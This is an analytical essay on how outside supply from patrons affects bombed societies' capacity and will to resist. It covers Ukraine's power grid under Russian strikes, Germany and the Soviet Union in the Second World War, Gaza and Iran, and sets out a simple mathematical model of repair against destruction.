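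The IEA attributed Ukraine's survival in the first two winters partly to mild weather and a large fall in demand. The winter of 2025–26 was severe and the power cuts were far worse, which suggests that the weather matters about as much as anything Ukraine's patrons send.

Engineers have protected the most important equipment with nets, sandbags and cages of stones, which stop fragments, and with reinforced concrete shells, which can withstand a direct hit from a drone. By the end of August 2026 Ukraine had about 200 of these shells and was building another 280. It is also spreading its generation among many small plants, so that no single missile can do much damage. About 400 megawatts of small gas-fired generation came into use in a year, according to *Большинство областей Украины вошли в зиму с графиками отключений* (Савенко, 2026), which cites the IEA. Such generators are useful for a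 hospital or a pumping station, but their combined capacity is only about 4 per cent of what was lost in the previous winter.

Ukraine makes many of its own defences against drones. *The winter war* (Popova, 2026) reports that small mobile teams shoot down 95 to 99 per cent of ordinary Shaheds, but no more than 40 to 60 per cent of jet-powered ones. Many team members are volunteers who train to fly interceptor drones while working other jobs. One unit in Kyiv says it shot down a cruise missile in 2024 with a machine gun made in 1942. New Ukrainian interceptors fast enough to catch jet drones had only just finished testing in September. If factories can make enough of them, Ukraine may recover much of the protection it lost in the summer without waiting for a patron.

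Ukraine's nuclear reactors may matter more than any of this. It controls nine, with a total capacity of about 7.5 GW. If all of them were running in January 2026, they supplied about two thirds of the country's remaining dispatchable power and three times what the lines from Europe could carry. Over the winter Russia hit virtually every power station except the nuclear ones. Huxiu attributes this to their solid buildings, but Russia may also want to avoid releasing radiation that could reach its own territory or NATO's. The reactors are therefore a sanctuary within Russia's range that depends on Russian restraint.

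Russia has looked for ways around that restraint. Re: Russia (2025), an analysis project, listed destroying the infrastructure that supports the nuclear plants among the campaign's three aims, since this could force the reactors to shut down. A reactor cannot deliver power without working transformers and lines. The plants also need foreign fuel, which Ukraine now buys from the American company Westinghouse instead of from Russia.

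### When the United States stopped giving

The United States was Ukraine's largest military donor until 2025. Its military aid then fell by 99 per cent, which the Kiel Institute's *Ukraine support after 4 years of war* describes as a full withdrawal. European military aid rose to 67 per cent above its average for 2022 to 2024, but total military aid was still 13 per cent below its average for those years. Financial and humanitarian aid from all donors fell by about 5 per cent. By March 2026, the European Union and its members had provided €195 billion in total aid since the invasion, compared with €115 billion from the United States.

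These percentages also imply that Europe's increase replaced almost three quarters of the lost American military aid, if other donors are small enough to ignore. If *E* and *U* are average yearly military aid from Europe and the United States before the cut, then 1.67*E* = 0.87(*E* + *U*). *U* was therefore about 0.92*E*, or around 48 per cent of the total. Without the European increase, military aid would have fallen by nearly half rather than by 13 per cent.

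One patron can therefore replace another, at least financially. Germany and Britain provided much of the increase, while southern and eastern Europe gave less than before. Ukraine did not submit after losing its largest military donor. In the poll cited earlier, three quarters of Ukrainians still rejected Russia's main demands in December 2025, a year into the American withdrawal. Serbia, by contrast, had nobody else to turn to when it lost Russia's support in 1999, and it gave in within a day.

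The test is weaker than it looks, because American factories never stopped supplying the war. The Kiel Institute's *Ukraine Support Tracker* (2026) reports that European donors bought at least €3 billion of military aid from American companies in the first half of 2026, about 30 per cent of what they bought from the arms industry. European governments also pay for American weapons through a NATO scheme called PURL, and more than 90 per cent of that aid came from American military stockpiles. The United States had changed from a donor into a seller, much as it had been to Britain before Lend-Lease. Europe replaced the American money, but the Kiel Institute sees only limited alternatives to the Patriot air-defence system.

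Military aid to Ukraine in the first half of 2026 almost matched the previous year's level, but average monthly financial and humanitarian aid was 41 per cent lower. That gap may narrow, because European institutions allocated nearly €11 billion in May and June as the new loan began. These figures are for aid that governments have allocated, and weapons and cash can arrive much later.

The defence researcher Fabian Hoffmann argues in *Прийдешня зима в Україні. Що росія може застосувати проти енергосистеми України* that spare equipment and European electricity are unlikely to make up fully for mass strikes in the coldest months, and that the supply of Patriot interceptors is critical. Imports and spares reduce the harm from a strike after it has happened, and his view fits the figures from the previous winter, when both were already near their limits.

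### Why Russia does not bomb Ukraine's suppliers

Russian missiles regularly hit power stations in western Ukraine, close to the borders of Poland, Slovakia, Hungary and Romania. The same missiles could reach the plants across those borders that export electricity to Ukraine, the Polish refineries that send it diesel, and the depots and railways that handle weapons bound for Ukraine. Russia has not attacked these targets, apart from its covert campaign in Europe.

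Russia has probably not attacked the supplies while they are in neighbouring countries because it fears a wider war, since distance cannot be the reason. All four neighbours belong to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Three of those members, the United States, Britain and France, have nuclear weapons. By attacking them, Russia would risk a war with NATO to stop supplies that have not so far prevented it from fighting Ukraine. American presidents made a similar judgement about Chinese territory during the Vietnam War.

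Russia has had other reasons for restraint in particular cases. Hungary was Ukraine's biggest source of imported electricity in February 2026, but it was also buying Russian oil and blocking European money for Kyiv. Bombing its power stations would have hurt one of the governments most useful to Moscow. That doesn't explain Russia's restraint toward Poland, one of Ukraine's firmest supporters, so the alliance is probably the more general reason.

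NATO's protection stops at Ukraine's border, so Russia can attack the lines and substations inside the country that carry all its imported electricity. Re: Russia reported in November 2025 that damaging the grid in the far west was another aim of the campaign. Russia can therefore limit how much foreign power stations help Ukraine without attacking the stations themselves, much as Germany tried to limit what American farms and factories could supply by sinking ships in the Atlantic.

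## What happened to bombed societies with little outside help?

Few heavily bombed societies have relied entirely on their own resources. Germany had no patron between 1942 and 1945, but it took goods and workers from the countries it occupied. The Soviet Union moved arms factories beyond Germany's reach before most Allied aid arrived. Gaza depended on supplies that Israel, the country bombing it, could stop at the border. In each case the leaders kept refusing the attacker's terms after much of civilian life had broken down. The bombing of Iran in 2025 and 2026 adds little evidence because it is unclear how much help Iran received.

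### Germany's supplies from occupied Europe

Germany tripled its war production under bombing without a patron, but it had large foreign supplies, most of which it took by force. According to Harrison and Voth, its net imports in 1942 and 1943 were worth at least 20 billion Reichsmarks a year at pre-war prices, or about 15 per cent of national product. Over the whole war, occupied and dependent Europe contributed a net 93.6 billion Reichsmarks, close to a full year of Germany's pre-war output.

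Nazi leaders had planned to live off food from the East, but the occupied East provided only a tenth of that sum. Western Europe provided far more, largely through the "occupation costs" that Germany charged conquered countries. France alone paid more than 40 per cent of these charges in 1943. Germany also bought from neutral countries, and Swedish iron ore kept arriving through most of the war. The East contributed more through labour. Germany brought in more than seven million foreigners, most of them by force, and by 1944 they made up one in five civilian workers in industry, transport and agriculture.

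Harrison (1988), in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, calculated military spending as a share of national income before and after subtracting net imports. The difference measures supply from outside. For Germany it was 17 per cent of national income in 1942 and 16 per cent in 1943. For the Soviet Union, which received aid from two rich allies, it was 9 per cent in 1942 and 18 per cent in 1943. Relative to its size, Germany was drawing about as heavily on other countries as the Soviet Union was when American aid was near its peak. Japan, an island economy that had lost most of its imports by 1945, was much more isolated.

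Conquered territory was a less dependable source than a patron, because Germany needed troops to hold it and lost it as the Allied armies advanced. The usual index of German war production also obscures what the conquered countries contributed. It served to promote Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and it emphasised expensive weapons while their quality and reliability were declining. Harrison and Voth still think that much of the growth in production was real.

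### How German production adapted and then collapsed

Harrison and Voth divide the bombing into three periods. The shortfall in their figures is the gap between what German war industry produced and what it could have produced, allowing for lost territory. They measure it in index points, where 100 is average monthly output in January and February 1942.

| Period | Bombs on economic targets (thousand tons a quarter) | Of which on transport | Shortfall in war production (index points a quarter) |
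|---|---|---|---|
| April 1941–March 1943 | 7 | 1 | none |
| April 1943–June 1944 | 81 | 27 | 16 |
| July 1944–March 1945 | 285 | 113 | 123 |

Between the second and third periods, bombing increased three and a half times and the shortfall nearly eight times. German industry could absorb a great deal of damage up to a point, after which further damage increased the shortfall much more.

Germany absorbed the damage from the 1943 raids on Schweinfurt, the centre of its ball-bearing production. The raids destroyed up to half the industry's capacity, but the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production. Germany had started with more bearings than it needed, and it directed the remaining supply to arms factories.

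After the war, British investigators measured the effect of bombing on whole towns by comparing monthly output from April 1943 to June 1944 in 21 heavily bombed towns and 14 that bombers had largely left alone. The difference in growth between the two groups was the effect of bombing, if they would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Output rose in both groups, but in the bombed towns it fell 13.7 per cent short of the others. War production fell only 6 per cent short, and that gap narrowed as the Germans became better at shifting losses onto civilian industry.

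The comparison probably understates the damage, because it would have missed any output lost when a factory in an untouched town stopped work for want of supplies from a bombed one. An American estimate based on ten cities was higher, at 9 per cent of all German production in 1943 and 17 per cent in 1944. Even these serious losses left the country with most of its output.

Germany dispersed its factories to protect them from repeated raids, but this left it more exposed to attacks on the railways, because the scattered factories depended more on trains to bring them parts. It moved 4,100 factories in the year to November 1944, using more than 70 per cent of its available construction materials. The new sites were less efficient. German sources estimated that dispersal reduced the supply of Messerschmitt fighters by up to half between the summer of 1943 and early 1944.

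The Allies then bombed the railways, canals and bridges, most heavily from September 1944. Rail traffic collapsed in the 23 railway districts that aircraft attacked but held up in the other eight. War production fell one or two months after rail traffic did. The difference between districts is better evidence that bombing caused the collapse than timing alone, because the untouched districts belonged to the same country and the same failing war effort.

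Devereaux attributes the final fall in production to the loss of territory, but the timing counts against this as the main cause. By the British estimate, the potential output of the plants still in German hands did not fall until early 1945, but actual output began to fall in the third quarter of 1944. However, the British based their estimate on each plant's capacity, which doesn't fall when foreign materials stop arriving. Germany lost France, its richest source of supply, in the same months that the railway campaign intensified. The loss of occupied Europe may therefore have hurt German factories in a way these figures don't measure.

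### German morale and the decision to fight on

Much of the growth in German arms production came from resources diverted from civilians, who by 1943 were consuming 20 per cent less than in 1939. The daily ration for a member of a worker's family fell from about 2,400 calories at the start of the war to under 1,700 in its last winter. In Bavarian towns the yearly death rate rose from 122 per 10,000 people to 191 in 1944, while in the Bavarian countryside, which had more food and fewer raids, it rose from 127 to 145.

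The Nazi leaders could have demanded such sacrifices sooner. They held back because they reasonably feared a repeat of 1918, when hunger and strikes had preceded a revolution. Harrison and Voth summarise research that used treason trials to date the start of resistance in German towns during 1943 and 1944. Among towns that the Allies bombed at least once, resistance began in 17.6 per cent of the months with a raid and 7.6 per cent of the months without one. It is plausible that resistance began more often in months with a raid, but the size of these rates is doubtful. The research found resistance in only 48 of the bombed towns, and the rates would imply that it began about 20 separate times in each of them over two years.

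However widespread resistance was, it did not change the government's decision to keep fighting. The regime fought on for about eight months after production began to fall, until Allied armies had overrun most of the country. The American survey found that depressed and discouraged workers were not necessarily unproductive, and most Germans kept going to work. If will means the leaders' refusal to surrender, Germany's will clearly outlasted its capacity. Ordinary Germans were less willing to continue, but they had no safe way to act on that.

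### The Soviet rear area

The Soviet Union created a sanctuary within its own borders. After Germany invaded in June 1941, workers dismantled factories in the west of the country and sent them by rail to the Volga, the Urals, Siberia and Central Asia. Official Soviet histories count about 1,500 large enterprises moved by the end of the year. The Soviets moved them more to escape German armies than German bombers, but most of the new sites were also out of the bombers' regular reach, partly because Germany never built a fleet of four-engined strategic bombers.

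In a 1988 article, Harrison credits the evacuation with saving the Soviet Union's specialised arms plants. The central government directed it, though local officials and managers moved many plants without waiting for permission. At American prices, Soviet output of combat munitions rose from $8.5 billion in 1941 to $11.5 billion in 1942, even though Germany had occupied much of the industrial west. Before the war, the government had also placed arms orders with many civilian factories, which could then convert quickly to arms production.

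By the end of 1941, everything outside the arms industry was in what Harrison calls "an utter shambles". Saving the arms factories had kept the army supplied, but they could not run for long without steel, coal, electricity and trains, and their workers needed food and housing. The government took until late 1942 to restore a rough balance.

Allied aid came too late to explain how the Soviet Union survived this crisis, just as Lend-Lease came too late to explain how Britain survived the Blitz. Harrison (1993), in *The Soviet Economy and Relations with the United States and Britain, 1941-1945*, reports that about 57 per cent of Lend-Lease goods, by value, arrived between July 1943 and the end of 1944. By then the German army had already lost major battles at Moscow, Stalingrad and Kursk to Soviet forces that relied mostly on Soviet-made weapons. The aid was late partly because Arctic convoys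 had to pass German submarines and aircraft, and the Allies needed time to develop the longer routes through Iran and across the Pacific.

In 1943, once the aid was arriving in bulk, it supplied 14 per cent of all the resources available to the Soviet economy. This is a slightly different measure from the 18 per cent of national income given earlier. Later histories often repeated a Soviet figure of "only" 4 per cent, which Harrison considers misleading. In 1944, imports made up a quarter, by value, of the food and fuel the army used, and an eighth of its equipment.

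Civilians benefited even when the goods went to the army, because imports freed Soviet workers for other tasks, as they had in Britain. No more than half of the additional resources available in 1943 and 1944, compared with 1942, went to defence. Harrison estimates that without aid the loss would have fallen about equally on the armed forces and on civilian needs.

Soviet civilians could hardly have borne it. Consumption per worker outside defence had fallen to 60 per cent of its 1940 level by 1942, and it fell sharply again in 1943, when many people were already starving to death. Soviet leaders kept refusing to submit while the civilian economy collapsed, much as German leaders did two years later. Unlike Germany, the Soviet Union had enough remote territory to keep making arms, and then received help in time to begin rebuilding.

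### Gaza

Gaza had no remote territory. It is about 40 kilometres long and at most 12 wide, with about 2.1 million people. Israel began bombing it in October 2023, after Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed it, led an attack on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people. Israel also invaded on the ground, so aircraft caused only part of the destruction.

The Palestinian statistics bureau counts 201,290 damaged buildings in Gaza up to June 2026, 82 per cent of the total, according to Ammon News' *82% of Gaza buildings damaged, statistics Agency Says* (2026). Of these, 134,422 were complete losses, more than half of all buildings in Gaza. The count is based on analysis by UNOSAT, the United Nations satellite centre, according to Anadolu Agency's *İsrail soykırımında binaların yüzde 82'sinin zarar gördüğü Gazze'de Filistinliler barınma mücadelesi veriyor*. About 90 per cent of the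 water and sanitation system is damaged or destroyed. Up to 70 per cent of households have only six litres of water per person a day, less than half the World Health Organization's minimum.

The death toll in Gaza is also much higher, relative to population, than in the other bombing campaigns. Altawell (2026), in *82% of Gaza buildings damaged in Israeli genocide, Palestinian statistics agency says*, puts it at more than 74,000, or over 3 per cent of the population. The Strategic Bombing Survey's figure for Germany was 0.5 per cent. The comparison is rough, since the Gaza figure includes fighters and people who died in ground fighting. Even so, the toll is too high for anyone in Gaza to have held out because the bombing was light.

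Foreign governments and the United Nations were willing to feed Gaza, but Israel controlled whether the food got in. For about eleven weeks from early March 2025, it let in no supplies. In August the IPC, the UN-backed system for classifying hunger, confirmed a famine in the area around Gaza City, a finding that Israel rejected. More food entered after the ceasefire of October 2025, and in December the IPC reported that no part of Gaza was still in famine. Few other cases show the effect of cutting off and restoring outside supplies so clearly, although the fighting had also eased by then, which made it safer to distribute food.

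Supplies in Gaza remained precarious more than a year after the ceasefire. On 5 November 2026, OCHA, the UN office that coordinates relief, warned in its *Humanitarian Situation Report* (2026) that the number of free meals could fall by about 45 per cent if Israel kept blocking supplies from Egypt. In December, OCHA reported that aid agencies had unloaded 1,419 lorries in November, down from 2,198 in October. At least 26 health facilities were at risk of running out of fuel within a week. According to OCHA's report of 26 November, essential winter goods cost more than eight times as much in Gaza as on the international market.

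Israel caused only part of the shortages. Donors had also paid too little, and aid agencies had less cargo ready to send. Even if every expected delivery of winter shelter supplies had entered Gaza, the programme would still have lacked 51 per cent of the money it needed. A society in Gaza's position depends on donors to keep paying and on its attacker to let the goods through.

People in Gaza also had little chance of escaping the danger. By the autumn of 2026 they were living in less than 40 per cent of the Strip. Very few had been able to leave it during the war, whereas Ukraine's refugees could cross into four European Union countries. In August, 94 per cent of people in Gaza needed shelter, according to UN agencies in Global Issues' *Middle East* (2026). The nearest thing to a sanctuary there was Hamas's tunnels, which protected fighters and hostages but not the general population.

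Hamas did not agree to disarm during two years of war. On 31 July 2026, nine months into the ceasefire, it said it would hand over its weapons in stages. The plan came from the Board of Peace, an American-led body that oversees the ceasefire, and also provided for a phased Israeli withdrawal, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Hamas Voices ‘Unease’ Over Board of Peace Comments on Gaza* (2026). Israel insisted on complete and verified disarmament before it would withdraw. Iran, long Hamas's main supplier of money and arms, had reportedly tried to persuade Hamas to reject the deal, according to i24NEWS's *Trump announces Board of Peace reached agreement for disarmament of Hamas* (2026). If so, Hamas agreed to disarm against its patron's advice, whereas Milošević had given in only after his patron changed sides.

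Whether this was submission is still disputed. Ben Kimon (2026) reported in early November, in *Trump's Gaza plan stalls as Israel's political deadlock deepens*, that Hamas was refusing to disarm. Hamas said on 30 November that it stood by the agreement, and Naharnet's *Hamas calls for 'genuine ceasefire' in Gaza* (2026) noted that Israel had yet to accept it and was still striking Gaza almost daily. Goldberg (2026), in *Trump's Board of Peace warns Gaza ceasefire could collapse, blames both sides*, reported that the Board blamed both sides for failing to meet their obligations.

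By August 2025 Gaza clearly could no longer feed itself, yet Hamas took almost another year to accept disarmament even in principle. This is strong evidence that an armed group can keep its will after the society around it has lost the means of ordinary life. It is weak evidence of what other people in Gaza wanted. They had no power to accept Israel's terms on Hamas's behalf, so their endurance was not a decision to keep fighting.

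### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel bombed Iran for twelve days in June 2025, and the United States joined in with strikes on three nuclear sites. The war was too short to test whether Iranian society could withstand sustained bombing.

The American and Israeli war that began in February 2026 was a harder test. It caused $270 billion in damage and pushed four million people into poverty, according to Hussain (2026) in *Iran survived 3 months of war. Can it survive the aftermath?* The state survived, and by June Mojtaba Khamenei had succeeded Ali Khamenei as supreme leader, as Horsley, Sherlock and colleagues (2026) report in *Here's how much the Iran war cost*. That month Iran and the United States signed a memorandum extending an existing ceasefire. The truce was still fragile three weeks later, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Iran’s economy faces long road to recovery as fragile truce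 tested* (2026).

The will of Iran's leaders, at least, therefore survived heavy damage to the economy. The state of Iran's capacity is less certain. In August the head of Iran's chamber of commerce said that the economy had moved past the shock of the war, according to Press TV's *Iran’s economy has moved past ‘war shock,’ chamber chief says* (2026). This is weak evidence of recovery, because the Iranian state owns Press TV and business leaders have reasons to sound confident after a war.

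How much outside supply Iran received is the larger uncertainty. China bought most of Iran's exported oil before the war, which was a possible source of money, and Iran's land borders with seven countries offered many possible routes for goods. But buying discounted oil does not necessarily make China a patron, and the borders helped only if someone sent supplies across them. Without figures for what reached Iran during the war, it cannot be reliably grouped with either the aided or the unaided societies. Its size and hardened sites gave it more internal sanctuary than Gaza had, and these could explain much of its endurance even without foreign help.

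### What studies of insurgency add

Insurgencies (armed rebellions against a government or an occupier) are far more common than long bombing campaigns, so researchers can compare more cases. In *External Assistance* (2006), Jeffrey Record, an American defence scholar, argued that outside help commonly enables insurgent victories but does not guarantee them. He found few if any insurgents who had defeated a determined and capable government without it. He was partly replying to scholars who explained such victories by stronger will or better strategy. He noted that the American colonists who fought Britain had both, but also had French support.

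Ben Connable and Martin Libicki examined 89 insurgencies in RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (2010). In conflicts with a clear winner, insurgents with a state sponsor won more often than they lost, while those whose sponsor withdrew usually lost. Insurgents with a sanctuary also did better than those without one. These results support the view that patrons and sanctuaries matter, although some of the difference is probably because patrons tend to back likely winners.

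The findings apply only partly to bombed societies, because insurgents need much less. A guerrilla force can fight with a few lorryloads of supplies a day, as the North Vietnamese did in the South. Its members can often buy food from farms and shops that the government they are fighting has good reason to protect. A bombed city needs water, electricity and thousands of tons of food, and the attacker may be destroying the systems that deliver them. Enough outside help to sustain an insurgency could therefore be too little to keep a city from starving.

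Record and RAND also studied who won, but a society can withstand bombing without winning. An insurgent group that has lost its sponsor may have no realistic chance of victory and still fight on for years. The studies are therefore better evidence of how outside help affects capacity than of how it affects will.

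## When does outside supply decide whether a bombed economy recovers?

A bombed economy's recovery depends on outside supply when bombs destroy equipment faster than its own people can restore it and a patron can deliver the difference in time. If domestic repair is faster than destruction, outside help speeds up the recovery but doesn't decide it. If the gap is larger than any patron can fill, help only slows the decline. A simple model illustrates these cases with invented figures, which are not estimates of what happened in any war.

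### Repair against destruction

Let *K* be working capital, which here means the power stations, factories, railways and other equipment still in working order. Each month bombing destroys a share *b* of it. Domestic repair restores a share *r*, on the assumption that an economy with more working equipment can repair more. A patron adds *A* units a month. The rate at which working capital changes is then:

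d*K*/d*t* = (*r* − *b*)*K* + *A*

If *r* is greater than *b*, working capital grows without a patron. If *b* is greater, working capital shrinks towards zero without aid, but with steady monthly aid of *A* it settles at *A*/(*b* − *r*), where each month's aid equals the damage left after repair.

Suppose working capital, *K*, starts at 100, the attacker destroys 10 per cent of it a month and repair restores 6 per cent. Without aid, *K* shrinks by 4 per cent a month and halves in about 17 months. Aid of 4 units a month holds it at 100, while aid of 2 units lets it fall towards 50. Recovery is as slow as decline. If *K* has already fallen to 50 when aid of 4 units a month begins, it takes another 17 months to climb back to 75.

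Real economies can move between recovery and decline. Ukraine restored generating capacity faster than Russia destroyed it between spring 2024 and autumn 2025, but over the next three or four months its capacity fell by roughly 10 per cent a month. This decline was much faster than the one in the example, but it lasted one winter.

Germany may have repaired its factories faster than bombing destroyed them for most of the war. Harrison and Voth report that bombing destroyed about a sixth of industrial fixed capital in the area that Britain and the United States later occupied. Yet in 1945 West German industry had 20 per cent more fixed capital, by gross value, than in 1936. Some of that growth came before the heavy raids, so the figures don't prove that repair still outpaced destruction in 1944.

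An untouched region of the same size, with the same 6 per cent capacity to build, can send up to 6 units a month without shrinking. The bombed region needs 4, so at least two thirds of the shipments must get through. A larger patron can lose more on the way. One twice the size of the bombed region could send 12 units, and only a third would have to arrive. In the decisive years of the Second World War, the American economy was twice the size of the British and Soviet economies combined, according to a column on the economics site VoxEU.

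Outside supply can come from undamaged parts of the attacked country. In its 1979 study *The Effects of Nuclear War*, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment expected these areas to take in evacuees, send out rescue teams and produce as much as they could. It concluded that how well they did this would largely determine whether the country became economically viable again.

A surplus helps only if its owner is willing to share it. Harrison and Voth note that Germany and Italy failed to integrate their war economies because, as allies, neither could coerce the other. The Western Allies and the Soviet Union cooperated much more, and Harrison and Voth describe that cooperation as essentially the same process as economic warfare, "but with opposite sign". In the model, too, a unit of aid adds exactly as much as a unit of damage removes.

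A patron can therefore help as much by preventing damage as by replacing what the bombs destroy. If foreign interceptors cut the rate of destruction from 10 to 6 per cent a month, they help an economy of 100 units as much as 4 units of supplies a month would. Air defence also saves people, a benefit the equation leaves out.

### When both regions are under attack

Suppose there are two regions of 100 units each, with no outside supplier. Each region receives whatever the other sends, so the transfers cancel when the two equations are added. If the attacker destroys 10 per cent of each region a month and repair restores 6 per cent, the total of 200 shrinks by 4 per cent a month. Sharing can change which region suffers more, but it cannot stop the total from shrinking, and any cargo lost on the way reduces it further.

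The result is different if the attacker can destroy only a fixed amount each month. If it destroys 10 units, split evenly between the two regions, each loses 5 and can repair 6, so neither needs help.

| Attack | Change in the total in the first month, one region untouched | Change in the total in the first month, both regions attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent of each region attacked | +2 | −8 |
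| Fixed total of 10 units | +2 | +2 |
| Fixed total of 15 units | −3 | −3 |

The left-hand column assumes that all aid arrives. Losing the untouched region changes the outcome only in the first row, where the attacker's destructive power doubles along with the number of targets. A fixed attack of 15 units would overwhelm the two regions with or without sanctuary. Losing sanctuary is therefore fatal in itself only if the attacker's power grows with the number of targets. In this example, a rise in total damage from 10 units to just over 12 would be enough.

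A fixed attack is also more dangerous to a small economy than to a large one. An attack that destroys 10 units a month would wipe out a single region of 100 units in about 15 months if the region had no help, because its capacity for repair shrinks as it does while the attack stays the same. The two regions together can repair 10 units a month only while they have at least 167 units between them. If an opening blow destroyed more than a sixth of their equipment, they would eventually collapse even if the attacker never grew stronger.

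### Concentrated attacks and growing ones

Russia's campaign against the Ukrainian grid gives some support to the idea that spreading an attack across many targets weakens it. In the first winter, Russia struck across the whole country to bring down the national grid. By the autumn of 2025 it was attacking region by region, as Blackburn (2025) reports in *Russia's new energy assault strategy pushes Ukraine into another winter of blackouts*. *On the eve of a heating season* (2025), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, describes the same change. In Ukrinform's *Russia shifts tactics*, Ukraine's deputy energy minister, Mykola Kolisnyk, said that Russia had earlier tried to hit "everything everywhere" and that the new approach made quick repairs harder.

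Concentrating an attack also lets the attacker overwhelm local defences, an advantage the model leaves out. Suppose two sites can each shoot down ten drones. If the attacker sends ten to each, none gets through, but if it sends all twenty to one site, ten get through. Oleksandr Kharchenko, a Ukrainian energy analyst whom Blackburn interviewed, said Russia was sending about six drones at each defensive position around a site and another ten at the site itself.

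Kharchenko also attributed the change to better protection of the national network and to its operators having learned how to respond. Russia had meanwhile roughly tripled the scale of its attacks, so the greater damage in 2025 doesn't show how much concentration achieved by itself.

The pattern continued in 2026. Katola (2026), in *Russia’s energy war against Ukraine follows a pattern, Zelenskyy says*, reports that Russia was hitting one region for days at a time and that one region had been hit 131 times since September. If that figure is comparable with the energy ministry's count of just over 1,000 strikes, the region was hit about three times as often as it would have been had the strikes been spread evenly across Ukraine's 24 regions.

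Spreading an attack across several sites can sometimes help the attacker, since a repair crew can be in only one place. *Policies for Multi-Agency Recovery of Physical Infrastructure After Disasters* (2020) models damaged sites that get worse until a crew reaches them. In its easier case, a crew restores one site faster than all the others together deteriorate. If there are ten sites and each loses 1 per cent a month while it waits, the crew has to restore more than 9 per cent a month to meet that condition.

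The Russian and Allied attacks both varied in size. Allied long-range bombers dropped 54,000 tons on occupied Europe in 1942, 227,000 in 1943 and nearly 1.2 million in 1944. The attackers also lost fewer bombers per ton dropped as German defences weakened. The Royal Air Force dropped barely 50 tons for each bomber it lost in most of 1941 and 1942, and almost 500 in the autumn of 1944. In the model, *b* would rise as *K* fell, so decline would be faster than the simple equation predicts.

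This growth came mainly from Allied factories and the wearing down of German fighters, and did not depend on the number of German towns to bomb. An attacker's power grows with the number of targets only under particular conditions. A conqueror may use captured factories and workers, as Germany did in occupied Europe, or a state may have already built enough weapons for every target on its list, as the nuclear powers could in the Cold War.

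### Attacks that come at different times

Two regions whose economies are both shrinking can sometimes recover by exchanging goods if their worst months don't coincide. Ecologists have used nearly the same equations to study animals that move between habitats. Katriel (2021), in *Dispersal-induced growth in a time-periodic environment*, proved that movement can make two declining populations grow if their growth rates vary and their bad periods come at different times, but not if the rates are constant or identical.

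In one of Katriel's examples, two populations each shrink on average, but one has its good periods while the other has its bad ones. Both grow if there is a moderate amount of movement between them, and both die out if there is too little or too much. The changes also have to be slow enough for a population to build up during its good period.

Benaim, Lobry and colleagues (2023) prove in *When can a population spreading across sink habitats persist?* that, even with sharing, the total cannot grow faster in the long run than a single region would if it always had the best growth rate available at that moment. This is because the transfers cancel when the regions' equations are added together. Suppose an attacker alternates between two regions, destroying 20 per cent a month in the one under attack. Each region shrinks by 14 per cent a month under attack and grows by 6 per cent when left alone,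 an average loss of 4 per cent. The best rate available is always 6 per cent, so survival is at least possible. If the attacker instead destroys 10 per cent of both regions every month, the best available rate is a loss of 4 per cent, and no pattern of sharing can prevent decline.

The ecological results probably exaggerate what sharing could do for most economies. Animals can leave a bad habitat, but most economies can move only their new output, not fixed assets such as power stations. The Soviet evacuation of 1941, which moved whole factories, is one of the few close equivalents to animals changing habitat.

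*Stochastic population growth in spatially heterogeneous environments* (2011) gives a condition for regions whose fortunes vary at random. Let *μ* be the average growth rate before subtracting the cost of fluctuations, *σ*² the size of the fluctuations, *n* the number of regions and *ρ* the correlation between them, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. Populations that move freely survive if:

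*μ* − [(*n* − 1)*ρ* + 1]*σ*²/2*n* > 0

If *μ* is 6 per cent a month and *σ*²/2 is 10 per cent, each region alone would shrink by 4 per cent a month. Two regions survive together if the correlation between them is below 0.2. A very large number of regions can survive together at a correlation of almost 0.6. At a correlation of 1, adding regions makes no difference, because none is doing well when another needs help.

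### Where the model breaks down

In the model, all equipment is interchangeable, but in practice a shortage of one part can stop everything else. Suppose 5 of the 100 units are large transformers, which the country cannot make but needs to run everything else, and the attacker destroys a tenth of them each month. Importing half a unit of transformers a month would replace the losses. If the country received 4 units of other equipment instead, the whole economy would still shrink by 10 per cent a month. North Vietnam received aid worth about six times the damage it suffered, by the CIA's count, but still lost most of its electricity.

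Attackers have often overestimated how many parts are indispensable. The economist Mançur Olson, whose work the VoxEU column summarises, argued that Germany could absorb the raids on Schweinfurt's ball-bearing plants through substitution. Many German machines used ball bearings where plain bearings would do. Olson argued that whether something is a necessity depends on its use, not on the type of good. Substitution works best in a rich economy, where a product has many inessential uses, and when the attacker cuts off only part of the supply.

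Germany could not replace enough of the fuel it lost to bombing, either with a substitute or with outside supply. Its synthetic oil was already a substitute for the natural oil it lacked. Repeated raids in the summer of 1944 pushed synthetic output below consumption, and in August Germany lost access to the Romanian oilfields. By December, its plans for an offensive in the Ardennes relied on capturing Allied fuel.

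Transport can limit aid however rich the patron is. If ports and railways can carry only 2 units a month, the economy in the first example falls towards 50, even if the patron has 100 units waiting at the dock. Transport also connects the parts of the bombed economy, so a factory-by-factory count of capital still in working order would not have explained why German war production collapsed late in 1944.

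Deaths reduce the ability to repair. If bombing killed or drove away a third of the people who do repairs, and repair fell in proportion, *r* would drop from 6 to 4 per cent. The aid needed to hold the economy at 100 would rise from 4 units to 6, which is everything an untouched region of the same size could spare. OTA expected a Soviet attack on American oil refineries to kill many of the people who knew how to build or run them, and to destroy many ports. Restoring the supply of refined oil would take years.

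Survivors also need housing near their work. Harrison and Voth report that by the end of the war the Allies had destroyed two fifths of the urban housing in western Germany and West Berlin. The housing shortage held back industrial recovery for years, although much of the industrial plant was usable. A patron can send engineers for a few months more easily than it can house millions of workers.

Finally, an economy damaged beyond a certain point may be unable to repair itself. OTA describes recovery from a large nuclear attack as a race to restore production before the survivors' stocks run out. If they lose, consumption falls to the level of new production, and this probably reduces production further. The decline would eventually stop, but perhaps at the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages. OTA thought organisation would be the hardest problem, because people won't leave home to work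 without some security and a reliable form of payment.

A threshold makes the timing of aid much more important. Suppose domestic repair stops once *K* falls below 50. Without aid, the economy in the first example reaches that point after about 17 months. If 4 units a month start arriving just before then, it recovers towards 100. If the same shipments start just afterwards, it keeps falling to 40 and stays there, because aid alone now has to offset the full 10 per cent rate of destruction. A patron would have to deliver more than 5 units a month to bring it back above 50. An untouched region of the same size could do that only if more than five sixths of its shipments arrived.

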